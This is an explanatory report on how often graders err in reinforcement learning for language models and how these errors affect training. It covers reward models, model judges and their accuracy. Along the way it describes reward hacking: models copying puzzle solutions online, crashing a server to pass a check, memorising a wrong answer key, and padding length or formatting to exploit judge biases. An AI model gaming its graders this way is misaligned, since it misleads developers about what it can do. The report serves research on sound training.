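# How often graders err in reinforcement learning for language models, and whether the errors shape what models pursue

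## What is a grader error, and when is a task invalid?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by scoring its attempts at a task and adjusting it to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of large language models use it late in training, after a model has learned to predict text from a very large body of writing. Software does nearly all of the scoring because people cannot read millions of answers. The software sometimes rewards wrong work or rejects correct work, and some of the tasks it scores have no solution. These faults can lower the quality of the finished model. They may also affect what the model pursues, because a model that learns from scores could learn to pursue the scores themselves.

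### The training loop

A round of training starts with a task, such as a geometry problem. The model being trained, called the policy, writes several separate responses. A grader, which is anything that turns a model's output into a score, gives each response a number called the reward. An update rule then adjusts the model's weights slightly to make the responses that scored well more likely. An episode is one attempt by the policy at one task, ending in a reward. The grader's verdict is the score it gives, whether or not that score is right, and the intended outcome is what the designers wanted the model to achieve.

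*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a run of this kind. Each step used 32 questions and 16 responses to each, or 512 episodes, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million episodes. The model's average score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during the run.

The update rule was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek had introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). It first converts rewards into advantages:

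$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward of response $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the mean reward of the group of responses to the same task, and $s$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage $A_i$ is the number of standard deviations by which a response's reward is above or below the group's mean. The update makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. A cap limits how far one step can move the policy, and a penalty keeps it near an earlier copy of itself. An older method, PPO, needs a second network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the reward of an average response, whereas GRPO uses the mean reward of a sampled group.

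Suppose that 4 of 16 responses are correct, and the grader gives 1 to those and 0 to the rest. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct response has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If the grader also accepts one wrong response by mistake, all five accepted responses have an advantage of 1.48, so the wrong one is reinforced as strongly as each of the four correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of grader errors, makes the general point that GRPO amplifies whatever the grader accepts.

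If a task is so hard that all 16 responses are wrong, and the grader rejects them all, the rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. The task then adds nothing to the update, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out. But if the grader mistakenly accepts one of the 16, that response gets an advantage of 3.87, the highest that pass-or-fail rewards allow in a group of this size. That is more than two and a half times the advantage it would get if the group also had four correct answers. Some variants narrow this gap. Dr. GRPO, for instance, does not divide by the standard deviation, so the two advantages are 0.94 and 0.69.

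### Graders and where they go wrong

Four kinds of grader do most of the grading. A reward model is a network trained on the preferences of people or another model to score responses. A model judge is a language model that reads a response and grades it, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric. An answer checker extracts the final answer from a response and compares it with an answer key. A test suite runs the code that the policy wrote and checks the output. When a program or a reference answer decides the reward, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). DeepSeek used answer checkers for mathematics, test suites for programming, and reward models for helpfulness and safety. It did not use reward models for reasoning tasks because, in its experience, policies learn to exploit them in large runs.

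Gupta and Joshi locate errors at four points in the loop. The answer key may be wrong or incomplete. The program may fail to extract the answer, for instance because the policy wrote it outside the box that the program reads. The checker may be too strict or too weak. One that compares strings of characters treats "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers, and a short test suite can miss a bug that shows up only on unusual inputs. Finally, the policy may have enough access to the grader to overwrite the tests. A defective task is a separate problem, because the fault is in the instructions or the environment before any grading starts.

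A model can learn a wrong answer from a wrong answer key. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic quotes parts of a response to a geometry problem whose correct answer is 24. The answer key used in training was wrong, and the model had been rewarded more for answering 48. In the response, the model works out 24 several times but keeps writing 48 as the result, and finally submits 48. Anthropic calls this pattern "answer thrashing" and often saw it on problems with a wrong answer key. Its analysis of the network's internal activity supported the view that the model had memorised the wrong answer. This evidence doesn't show how often answer keys are wrong, but it does establish that wrong keys get into the training of leading models and that the models learn from them.

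### Error rates, and what they are rates of

A false positive is a wrong response that the grader accepts, and a false negative is a correct response that it rejects. The false positive rate is the share of wrong responses that the grader accepts, and the false negative rate is the share of correct responses that it rejects. A false positive rate of 5% therefore means that the grader accepts 5% of wrong responses. It does not mean that 5% of rewarded responses are wrong, and the actual share is often far from 5%.

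Suppose 200 of 1,000 responses are correct, and a grader has a false positive rate of 5% and a false negative rate of 10%. The grader accepts 180 of the 200 correct responses and 40 of the 800 wrong ones, so 40 of the 220 rewarded responses (18%) are wrong. Many studies report the same facts as precision, the share of accepted responses that are correct (82% here), and recall, the share of correct responses that the grader accepts (90%).

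The 18% depends on how many responses were correct to begin with. With the same grader and the same two rates, the result runs from almost clean to worthless:

| Correct among 1,000 responses | Correct and rewarded | Wrong and rewarded | Wrong share of rewarded work | Wrong share of all verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 720 | 10 | 1.4% | 9.0% |
| 200 | 180 | 40 | 18% | 6.0% |
| 20 | 18 | 49 | 73% | 5.1% |
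| 0 | 0 | 50 | 100% | 5.0% |

As the tasks get harder, this grader's overall accuracy rises from 91% to 95%, while the work it rewards goes from nearly all right to all wrong (last two columns). An accuracy figure is therefore close to useless for judging a training run without the policy's success rate. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) gives a related warning that, in its own experiments, swapping the two error rates changes a grader's accuracy unless exactly half of the responses are correct. In the example with 200 correct responses, swapping the 5% and 10% error rates raises the number of wrong verdicts from 60 to 90, and the wrong share of rewarded work from 18% to 30%.

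All these rates depend on knowing which responses are correct. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) defines errors against a perfect grader, which it calls hypothetical because such a grader is often too expensive or technically infeasible. Its own experiments use sums of decimal numbers, where a program can compute the right answer. In other studies, the "ground truth" is a better but still imperfect grader. For example, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) graded the same programming tasks with two test suites, one averaging 3.1 tests per task and the other 105.4, and counted code as wrongly accepted if it passed the short suite but failed the long one. Gupta and Joshi report that, on closer inspection, only about half of the code counted this way was actually wrong.

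Even when a grader checks the final answer perfectly, whether it has erred depends on what the designers intend. If they want valid reasoning, a correct answer reached by a faulty argument is a false positive. So is an answer copied from a website if they want the policy to solve the puzzle itself. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman of CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, found models doing this on Cybench's cybersecurity puzzles, where some searched the internet for published solutions. They study the testing of finished models, but the same gap between the task the designers intend and the task they code exists in training. In its background to that work, NIST uses the evaluator's intent as the standard, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule or could have understood that its solution was unwelcome.

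### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

Two graders with identical error rates can have very different effects, because a policy can learn from some errors and not from others. Egashira and colleagues call an error random if the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the response is correct, and not on anything else about the task or the response. A teacher who occasionally ticks the wrong box while marking two hundred exam papers makes random errors if the slips have nothing to do with topic, handwriting or length. Pupils can do nothing to cause or avoid these slips. Similarly, the rate of random errors stays the same throughout training.

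A systematic error recurs whenever the task or the response has a certain property. For example, a spelling quiz whose key lists only "color" marks "colour" wrong every time, so a pupil who writes "colour" can learn to write "color" instead. A policy can likewise learn to avoid or produce the property during training, which changes the error rate, so a rate that researchers measured beforehand may no longer hold.

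An exploitable error is a systematic false positive that the policy can produce often enough for training to reinforce it. *Students uncover method to manipulate AI grading algorithm*, in The Independent, describes one that schoolchildren found in Edgenuity, a homework platform that scanned short answers for keywords. According to Edgenuity's website, on activities with such keywords, an answer with at least one of them would get 100% and an answer with none would get zero. After one boy got 50 out of 100 for his first history answer, his mother worked out the method by trial and error. He began writing two full sentences followed by a list of likely keywords, and by her account he then got full marks on every assignment.

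The definition requires both that the grader have the weakness and that the policy come across it. A loophole that no response hits earns no reward, so training cannot strengthen the behaviour that would use it. An error can also be exploitable on a very small scale. The wrong answer key behind Anthropic's geometry example rewarded one particular number on one problem, and the policy learned that number. Exploiting a weakness like Edgenuity's earns reward on every task with the same kind of grader, which makes such a weakness far more worrying.

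Reward hacking occurs when a policy gets a high verdict by means that do not achieve the intended outcome. The research organisation Epoch AI interviewed people about training tasks and environments, and respondents consistently named resistance to reward hacking as a key mark of quality. They also said it is hard to produce more tasks without lowering quality.

### Invalid tasks

A task is invalid if nobody can solve it as stated, if its answer key is wrong, or if the grader checks something that the instructions do not ask for. Published definitions differ slightly. *A Matter of TASTE* (2026), which deals with tests for tool-using agents, counts a task as valid if it is correct and a program can check success automatically. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) call a task valid if a system can solve it exactly when the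 system has the skill being tested. They define validity separately for the grading, which is valid if a pass means the system succeeded at the task.

Shortcuts and impossible tasks both violate Zhu and colleagues' condition on tasks. A shortcut lets a system without the skill pass. In τ-bench, a customer service test, the agent should refuse some requests, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket, and an agent that returns nothing passes those tasks. On an impossible task, a system with the skill fails, which Zhu and colleagues call a false negative. That label fits if the aim is to measure a system's ability, but it does not fit the definition above, which concerns single responses, because an impossible task has no correct response for the grader to reject.

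Because of this difference, we can't infer the share of wrong verdicts from the share of invalid tasks. On an impossible task with a sound grader, every response fails and every verdict is right, so under GRPO the task only wastes computation. If the grader is also weak, the same task becomes the worst case in the table above, where all rewarded work is wrong. A wrong key turns each correct answer into a false negative and each answer that matches the key into a false positive, so a group of 16 responses can contain anywhere from 0 to 16 wrong verdicts. Tests that call a function by a name that isn't in the instructions will reject good code that uses another name. A valid task can also produce many false positives if its tests check too little. We can't infer the effect on the trained model from either share, because it depends on which errors the policy can learn from.

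### Verdict or outcome

Suppose two models are trained on programming tasks. One writes code that does what the user asked for, and the other writes code that it expects the tests to accept. If the tests accept all working programs and no others, both models write the same code and earn the same rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) starts from this observation. It defines a model as reward-seeking to the extent that the model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, because a policy can learn a habit that earns undeserved rewards without representing a grader, and a reward-seeking model with a good grader may never hack.

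The two models act differently only in a divergent episode, where the verdict doesn't match the intended outcome. Hamin and Edelman give an example from cybersecurity tests. Models were supposed to break into a server through a particular flaw, but some flooded the server until it crashed, and the scoring program counted this as success. If an episode like that occurs in training, the model that aims at the verdict gets the reward, the model that aims at the outcome may not, and the update reinforces behavior the designers didn't want.

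Divergent episodes don't all favour a model that seeks the grader's verdict over one that seeks the outcome. A random error favours neither, because neither can predict it. A systematic false negative favours the model that attends to the grader, but often only for something as harmless as writing "0.5" where the checker rejects "1/2". Exploitable false positives create the largest gap between the two models, but only if the verdict-seeking model finds the exploit. The kind of error therefore matters as much as the count, and the count can mislead in both directions. If one episode in a hundred had diverged in DeepSeek's run, that would have been a small share of the training but about 53,000 episodes. Whether they could outweigh the five million in which both aims earned the same reward depends on how networks generalise, so grader accuracy alone can't settle the question. Even a perfect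 grader wouldn't settle it, because such a grader would give both models full reward every time and so wouldn't favour the one that cared about the outcome.

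## How often do reward models disagree with human preferences and with correct answers?

Developers often use a reward model as the grader when no program can check an answer, as with advice or essays. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared many open reward models on seven tests. The paper's own main model, which beat all earlier open ones, got between 4% and 23% of cases wrong, depending on the test. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because people disagree about which response is better. The rest matter more if training pushes the policy towards the responses that the reward model misjudges.

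### Fitting scores to choices

A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of a word. Its training data consist of prompts with two responses each, and a record of which response an annotator chose. The Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952, turns a pair of scores into the probability of a choice:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

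Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, and $r$ is the score. With equal scores the probability is 50%. A lead of 1 makes it 73%, and a lead of 2 makes it 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. As Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, set out, this means minimising the average of

$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,r_{\text{rejected}} - r_{\text{chosen}}}\right)$$

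This loss is 0.13 if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the other, and 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. If seven in ten annotators choose the first response, the loss is lowest when that response scores 0.85 points higher.

The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score for a prompt changes nothing. A high score therefore shows only that a response beats others, not that it is good. The formula also has no term for truth, so a reward model learns to favour correct answers only as far as the annotators recognised and chose them.

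To measure accuracy, researchers hold back some pairs from training. In *RewardBench*, an early public test from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), the reward model wins a comparison if it gives the chosen response the higher score. Some tests use several rejected responses per prompt, and the chosen one has to outscore them all. An accuracy of 80% means that the model fails to rank the chosen response first in 20% of cases. That 20% is not a false positive rate, because a reward model gives scores and doesn't accept or reject anything until someone picks a cut-off. With a cut-off, the rates of accepting wrong responses and rejecting correct ones can be very different. Gupta and Joshi report that AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics, accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones, on data in which researchers had created the wrong responses by corrupting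 correct ones.

### The ceiling set by human disagreement

Annotators often disagreed in early work on preference training. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites an agreement rate of about 63% for the helpfulness and harmlessness data that Anthropic published in 2022. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) reports about 73% agreement among labellers. Its reward model predicted the choices of labellers outside its training data about 70% of the time, so it agreed with people nearly as often as they agreed with each other.

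Newer agreement rates are a little higher where researchers wrote the instructions carefully. Human annotators in *TaP* (2025) agreed on nearly 80% of 300 samples. For *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a test with images, three annotators judged each example. Better instructions raised the rate of unanimous agreement on whether a response was correct from 61% to 75%.

Wang and colleagues looked at two datasets in which several people judged the same material. In MultiPref, annotators were split over which response was better in 46% of pairs. In HelpSteer2, ratings of the same response's helpfulness differed by at least two points on a five-point scale in 43% of cases. Annotators disagreed much less about harmlessness, giving fully consistent judgments on 87% of examples.

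People also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged 75 comparisons a second time after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of them. The rate was 74% where they had first called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, and some of the changed judgments may have been to "about the same" rather than to the other response. Still, the result suggests that a good part of the disagreement between annotators comes from each person's inconsistency and would remain even if they all had the same taste.

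These rates limit the accuracy that any reward model can reach, though the limit can be higher than the agreement rate. Suppose two annotators from the same pool agree 63% of the time, and a perfect reward model always picks the response that most of the pool prefers. If every pair of responses splits the pool 75 to 25, which gives about 63% agreement (0.75² + 0.25²), the perfect model matches a single annotator 75% of the time. But if the pool is unanimous on about a quarter of the pairs and evenly split on the rest, agreement is also about 63%, and the perfect model matches a single annotator only 63% of the time. The limit is therefore between 63% and 75%. With 80% agreement, it is between 80% and 89%.

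Language models are more consistent annotators. In *TaP*, they agreed with one another on more than 90% of samples. This makes their labels easier to predict but not necessarily correct, since models can share the same mistakes.

### The main tests

*RewardBench* (2024) has 2,985 prompts covering chat, reasoning and safety, each with a better and a worse response, so guessing scores 50%. The best models soon reached about 95%, but there are reasons to doubt that figure. According to *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), the developers of one leading model had to remove 4,957 pairs from its training data because they overlapped with the test's prompts. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on the test shared a base model or had very similar training data.

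Malik and colleagues built RewardBench 2 to be harder than the first version, and leading models scored 20 or more points lower on it. Most of its 1,865 prompts are previously unpublished questions from real users. Five of its six domains test factuality, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and following precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". Each prompt in these domains has one right response and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25%. The sixth domain uses questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. For these, the reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, without large gaps among the right ones.

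RM-Bench tests whether style can mislead a reward model. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) counts 1,327 prompts in the benchmark, with 529 in mathematics, 441 in safety, 228 in code and 129 in chat. The right and wrong responses come in plainer and more elaborate versions. In easy comparisons the right response is more elaborate, in normal ones the styles match, and in hard ones the wrong response is more elaborate. Guessing scores 50% on all three.

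The last test, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), comes from *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training against a reward model fitted to preferences. One part of PPE has about 16,000 pairs of responses, with a person's choice between the two. The other part has 2,555 prompts from mathematics, science, coding and instruction-following tests with known answers, and 32 responses to each prompt. Guessing at random which of two responses is better scores 50% on both parts.

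The table gives accuracies from Liu and colleagues for the strongest earlier open model in their main comparison, their own main model, and an experimental version of it. They trained the experimental version with extra data in which they had swapped labels that looked wrong.

| Test | Chance | INF-ORM-70B (2024) | Skywork-Reward-V2-8B (2025) | Experimental version (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 50% | 95.1% | 96.4% | 97.8% |
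| RewardBench 2 | 25% | 76.5% | 84.1% | 86.5% |
| RM-Bench | 50% | 75.4% | 92.8% | 96.0% |
| PPE, preferences | 50% | 64.2% | 77.3% | 79.8% |
| PPE, correctness | 50% | 64.4% | 83.4% | 87.2% |

Trained reward models seem to have advanced little on these tests since then. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (Weng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reproduces scores from the official leaderboards, and the best trained reward model it lists is still the main Skywork model. The gains of 2026 came from language models prompted to grade against written criteria. Weng and colleagues reached 85.1% on RewardBench 2 and 91.1% on RM-Bench this way, and *Skill-RM* (2026) reports 85.0% and 91.5%.

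*Open Rubric System* (2026) reports the highest score on RewardBench 2, 90.7%, and also reports 93.0% on RM-Bench. Its system compares responses side by side, whereas a reward model scores each one alone. A version that scored each response alone got 86.1% on RewardBench 2, which is a fairer figure to compare with reward models' scores. The paper's 82.3% on PPE preferences covers only the Chinese part of the test, with obvious label errors marked, so it isn't comparable to the 77.3% in the table.

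None of these error rates measures how often a reward model errs during training. RewardBench 2 deliberately includes difficult cases, and its responses come from 20 models and some human writers. A policy in training produces its own mix of responses, which changes as it learns.

### Preferred responses and correct ones

One part of PPE measures how often reward models agree with human preferences, and the other measures how often they favor correct answers. INF-ORM-70B scored about 64% on both, 14 points better than guessing, although it had scored 95% on RewardBench. The main Skywork model scored 77% on preferences and 83% on correctness. Disagreement among humans could account for most of its 23% error rate on preferences, but not for its 17% error rate on correctness, because those questions have known answers.

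Reward models judge some kinds of correctness much less accurately than others. On RewardBench 2, the same Skywork model scored 98% on staying on topic and 97% on safety, but 78% on mathematics and 66% on precise instructions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model that Malik and colleagues prompted to act as a judge, scored higher on mathematics (90%) than on staying on topic (81%). A likely explanation is that grading a mathematical answer takes some ability to solve the problem, and training on preference data does little to build that ability.

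Style can outweigh correctness. Skywork's earlier 27-billion-parameter model scored 89% on RM-Bench's easy comparisons, 72% on the normal ones and 42% on the hard ones, where the wrong answer has the fancier presentation. Random guessing would score 50%. INF-ORM-70B fell from 92% on the easy comparisons to 54% on the hard ones. The main model of 2025 fell only from 97% to 87%, so better data can remove much of the bias. The remaining error is systematic, and a policy can easily exploit it because adding headings and detail takes no skill at the task.

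In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a policy trained against a reward model with 7 billion parameters raised its reward by writing longer and longer responses. A policy trained against a 72-billion-parameter reward model had much more stable response lengths, did better on a chat test that adjusts for style, and scored about 3% higher on the 2025 AIME. Wording affects even reward models that score individual steps of reasoning. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy trained against one of these models that lost 43% of its gain in reward when researchers rephrased its responses.

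The effect of a confident tone is harder to isolate. The chat part of RM-Bench comes close because it pairs good answers by GPT-4o with versions that have factual errors inserted, so the wrong answer reads as confidently as the right one. The factuality part of RewardBench 2 includes responses from models told to make subtle mistakes, and the main Skywork model fails on 15% of the prompts in that part.

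Human annotators have the same difficulty if they can't look anything up. Liu and colleagues tested this by having people check the data for a reward model whose average test score was 71.0. Their checks raised the score by 0.4 points when they saw only the conversation and the two responses, and by 3.2 points when they had detailed guidelines, search engines and tools for running code.

### From accuracy to training results

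A more accurate reward model sometimes trains a better policy. Wang and colleagues trained the same policy against three reward models, and the results on a chat test followed the order of the reward models' average accuracy. But three models is a very small sample, and larger comparisons show a weaker link. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* found a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and training results among the top models.

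Malik and colleagues tested whether a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 predicts how well it works in two uses. The first was best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N responses and the reward model picks the one it scores highest. With N set to 16, accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the picked responses across 113 reward models. The second was reinforcement learning with PPO, tested with 17 reward models. Accuracy helped identify the poor ones, but reward models scoring anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% trained about equally good policies. Some of the most accurate did worse because they had a different starting model from the policy or had been trained on different kinds of prompts.

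*R-Align* (2026) trained copies of the same policy with two reward models that had similar accuracy on three tests. Reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy kept improving on general, scientific, coding and instruction-following tasks while the other collapsed.

Accuracy is an average over a fixed set of responses, while training favors the responses that score highest. Suppose a reward model ranks everything correctly, except that one response in a hundred contains an odd phrase that earns a huge undeserved score. Only about 2% of random pairs contain exactly one such response, so accuracy is at least 98%. But best-of-16 sampling has a 15% chance of picking a response with the phrase, and best-of-256 has a 92% chance. Reinforcement learning raises the chance further, because every reward for the phrase makes it more common in the next round.

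In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured how this plays out. Collecting human judgments throughout training would have cost too much, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. They fitted smaller proxy reward models to its choices, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and then fell. They measured how far the policy had moved from its starting point by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). The gain in gold score fitted these curves:

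$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

The constant $\alpha$ measures the early benefit of optimisation, and $\beta$ measures how quickly that benefit declines. Each method has its own values for both. The best-of-N curve is a parabola that peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the gain falls back to zero at twice that distance. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, and the gain falls back to zero at about 2.7 times that distance. Larger proxy reward models produced higher peaks.

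Best-of-16 sampling corresponds to a $d$ of only about 1.4, and reinforcement learning usually moves a policy much further. Distances under the two methods aren't strictly comparable, but the difference may partly explain why accuracy predicted best-of-16 results so much better than PPO results. Recent work has found similar declines. When Wang and colleagues used reward models to pick the best of up to 32 responses, the share of correct picks levelled off or fell for some of the models as the number of responses grew. Gupta and Joshi cite a small policy whose score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 71% to 31% when it was trained against a reward model for reasoning steps.

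Not every error does damage. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, studied a simplified policy that answers a single prompt. In the simplest version, the policy's inclination towards a response $y$ (its logit) changes at the rate

$$\pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - V\big)$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the current probability of the response, $r(y)$ its reward and $V$ the average reward. A response with a below-average reward loses ground, so it usually doesn't matter if that reward is wrong. An error on a very rare response also has little effect, because $\pi(y)$ is tiny.

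A reward model's error can even help training. Suppose a mediocre response has a probability of 50% and a correct reward of 0.6, the best response has a probability of 1% and a correct reward of 1, and all other responses have a correct reward of 0. With correct rewards, the mediocre response gains ground 21 times as fast as the best one, and the policy can get stuck on it for a long time. If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre response 0, that response loses ground, and the best response gains about 1.4 times as fast as before.

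Shang and colleagues prove that errors on rare responses have little effect if those responses start below a certain probability, but the threshold in their proof shrinks exponentially with the length of training. For a long run, the proof therefore covers only extremely rare responses and leaves open whether errors on the others do harm. This limit is consistent with the findings of Gao and colleagues. Shang and colleagues also devised versions of accuracy that give more weight to harmful errors. These usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy did across three model families, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

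Accuracy also doesn't measure how far apart the scores are. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin and colleagues, 2025), cited by Malik and colleagues, found that the spread of a reward model's scores over the policy's own responses affects training. A reward model could rank every response correctly and still give scores so close together that the policy hardly learns from them. GRPO avoids this problem by dividing by the scores' standard deviation, but that also magnifies tiny differences that may be noise.

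Gupta and Joshi describe a model judge that grades responses against a checklist. It was less accurate on RewardBench than specialised reward models, but training with it produced better policies. One possible reason is that a checklist splits the grade into separate questions, so a response that fools the judge on one question gains only part of the reward.

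## How accurate are language-model judges, and which of their biases get exploited in training?

Unlike a reward model, a model judge grades from written instructions, so developers can change what it rewards by editing a prompt. Its error rate depends heavily on the task. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model that many researchers have used as a judge, gets about 7% of verdicts wrong when the prompt includes the correct answer. On the most disputed points of a rubric, it gets about 44% wrong, where guessing would get 50% wrong.

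### Three ways to use a judge

A judge can compare two responses to the same task and pick the better one. Under GRPO, a response's reward is then the share of comparisons it wins against the rest of its group. A group of 16 responses needs 120 comparisons instead of 16 grades. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* that training with comparisons took about six times as long as training with a separate score for each response.

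A judge can also check a response against a reference answer, as an answer checker does. Unlike the checker, a language model can match "a quarter" to "0.25" without a rule written for it.

For tasks with no single right answer, the judge scores a rubric. It decides whether the response meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

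Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge finds the criterion met and 0 if not. Some rubrics also list faults, and a response earns a fault's weight by avoiding the fault.

### Agreement with people and with known answers

Raw agreement overstates a judge's skill, because guessing also gets some verdicts right. The usual correction is

$$\kappa = \frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

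where $a$ is the observed agreement and $c$ is the agreement expected by chance. Guessing gives 0 and perfect agreement gives 1.

*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested judges that have a reference answer on 1,000 questions from mathematics, logic and general reasoning. Each question had one right and one wrong response, and at least two people labelled every response. Several judges agreed with the labels about 95% of the time. Their errors cluster in certain kinds of answer. GPT-4o was right on only 78% of equations, which can be written in many equivalent forms. It was right on 87% of answers with several values, which judges often reject for listing the values in a different order from the reference.

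Judges do much worse without the reference answer, because they have to work out the correct answer themselves. The accuracy of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, fell from 95.8% to 78.9%, a fivefold increase in its error rate. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge without reference answers that rejected 68% of the wrong answers from weaker models but only 17% of those from stronger ones. This is a problem for a grader used in training, where the policy is supposed to get stronger.

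The harder version of VerifyBench consists of 1,000 responses on which five judges had split three to two. Of these responses, 71% are wrong, so a judge that rejected everything would score 71%. GPT-4o scored 73%, and the best judge scored 88%. Yan and colleagues noticed that larger models tended to err by accepting wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi find the same tendency in most studies of model judges. In one of those studies, a judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers to competition math problems and rejected 16.2% of correct ones.

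In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how accurately judges decide whether a response meets a single rubric criterion. They first had four judges grade whole rubrics and discarded every criterion on which all four agreed, so the test contains only disputed verdicts. The Easy part contains the verdicts on which the four judges agreed once they considered each criterion separately, and the Hard part contains those on which they still disagreed. The scores are balanced accuracies, which average the accuracy on met criteria with the accuracy on unmet criteria, so guessing gets 50%.

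The scores on the Hard part need some caution because its labels come from cases where two reasoning models, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, agreed. The highest score, 84.8%, belongs to o3, which was graded partly against its own judgments. People who checked a sample from both parts agreed with 85% of the labels (a kappa of 0.70), so the test reveals little about differences between very good judges, though it can identify weak ones. Gemini 3 Pro scored 83%, GPT-5.1 72%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 only 56%.

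Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (*Aletheia*, 2026) trained judges to pick the one correct program out of two to five without running any of them. The researchers checked the choices by running the programs. Random guessing would be right 32% of the time. The best judge, with 14 billion parameters, picked the correct program 88% of the time when the incorrect programs failed at least half of their tests, and 67% of the time when they passed 70% to 90% of their tests.

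The table applies the same correction for chance to all three uses.

| Use | Test | Judge | Agreement | Chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Aletheia, poor rivals | Trained 14B judge | 88% | 32% | 0.82 |
| Comparison | Aletheia, nearly correct rivals | Trained 14B judge | 67% | 32% | 0.51 |
| Reference answer | VerifyBench | gpt-oss-120b | 96% | 50% | 0.92 |
| Reference answer | VerifyBench | GPT-4o | 93% | 50% | 0.86 |
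| No reference answer | VerifyBench | Qwen3-32B | 79% | 50% | 0.58 |
| Rubric | RubricEval, Easy | gpt-oss-120b | 90% | 50% | 0.79 |
| Rubric | RubricEval, Easy | GPT-4o | 84% | 50% | 0.69 |
| Rubric | RubricEval, Hard | gpt-oss-120b | 76% | 50% | 0.52 |
| Rubric | RubricEval, Hard | GPT-4o | 56% | 50% | 0.12 |

These tests favour hard or evenly balanced cases. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) used a more ordinary mix, comparing judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 rubric verdicts in each field. It measured accuracy by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies passes and how well it identifies fails, with 100 as a perfect score. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored between 79 and 81, and the much cheaper GPT-4o-mini scored about 75. These scores are in the range of agreement between human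 graders on HealthBench, a test of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians. As with reward models, some of the error is therefore disagreement between human graders, which no judge could remove.

### Which biases a policy can use

Researchers have described several biases in language-model judges. A judge may favour a response because it comes first or second in a comparison (position bias), because it is long (length bias), because it has a certain layout (formatting bias), or because it resembles the judge's own writing (self-preference).

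A policy can exploit only some of these biases. It doesn't control whether its response comes first, so position bias only adds noise if the order is random. Researchers can cancel most of this bias by running each comparison in both orders, as Mahmoud and colleagues did. But a policy does control the length and layout of its responses, and to some extent their style, so the other three biases are systematic errors that training can reinforce.

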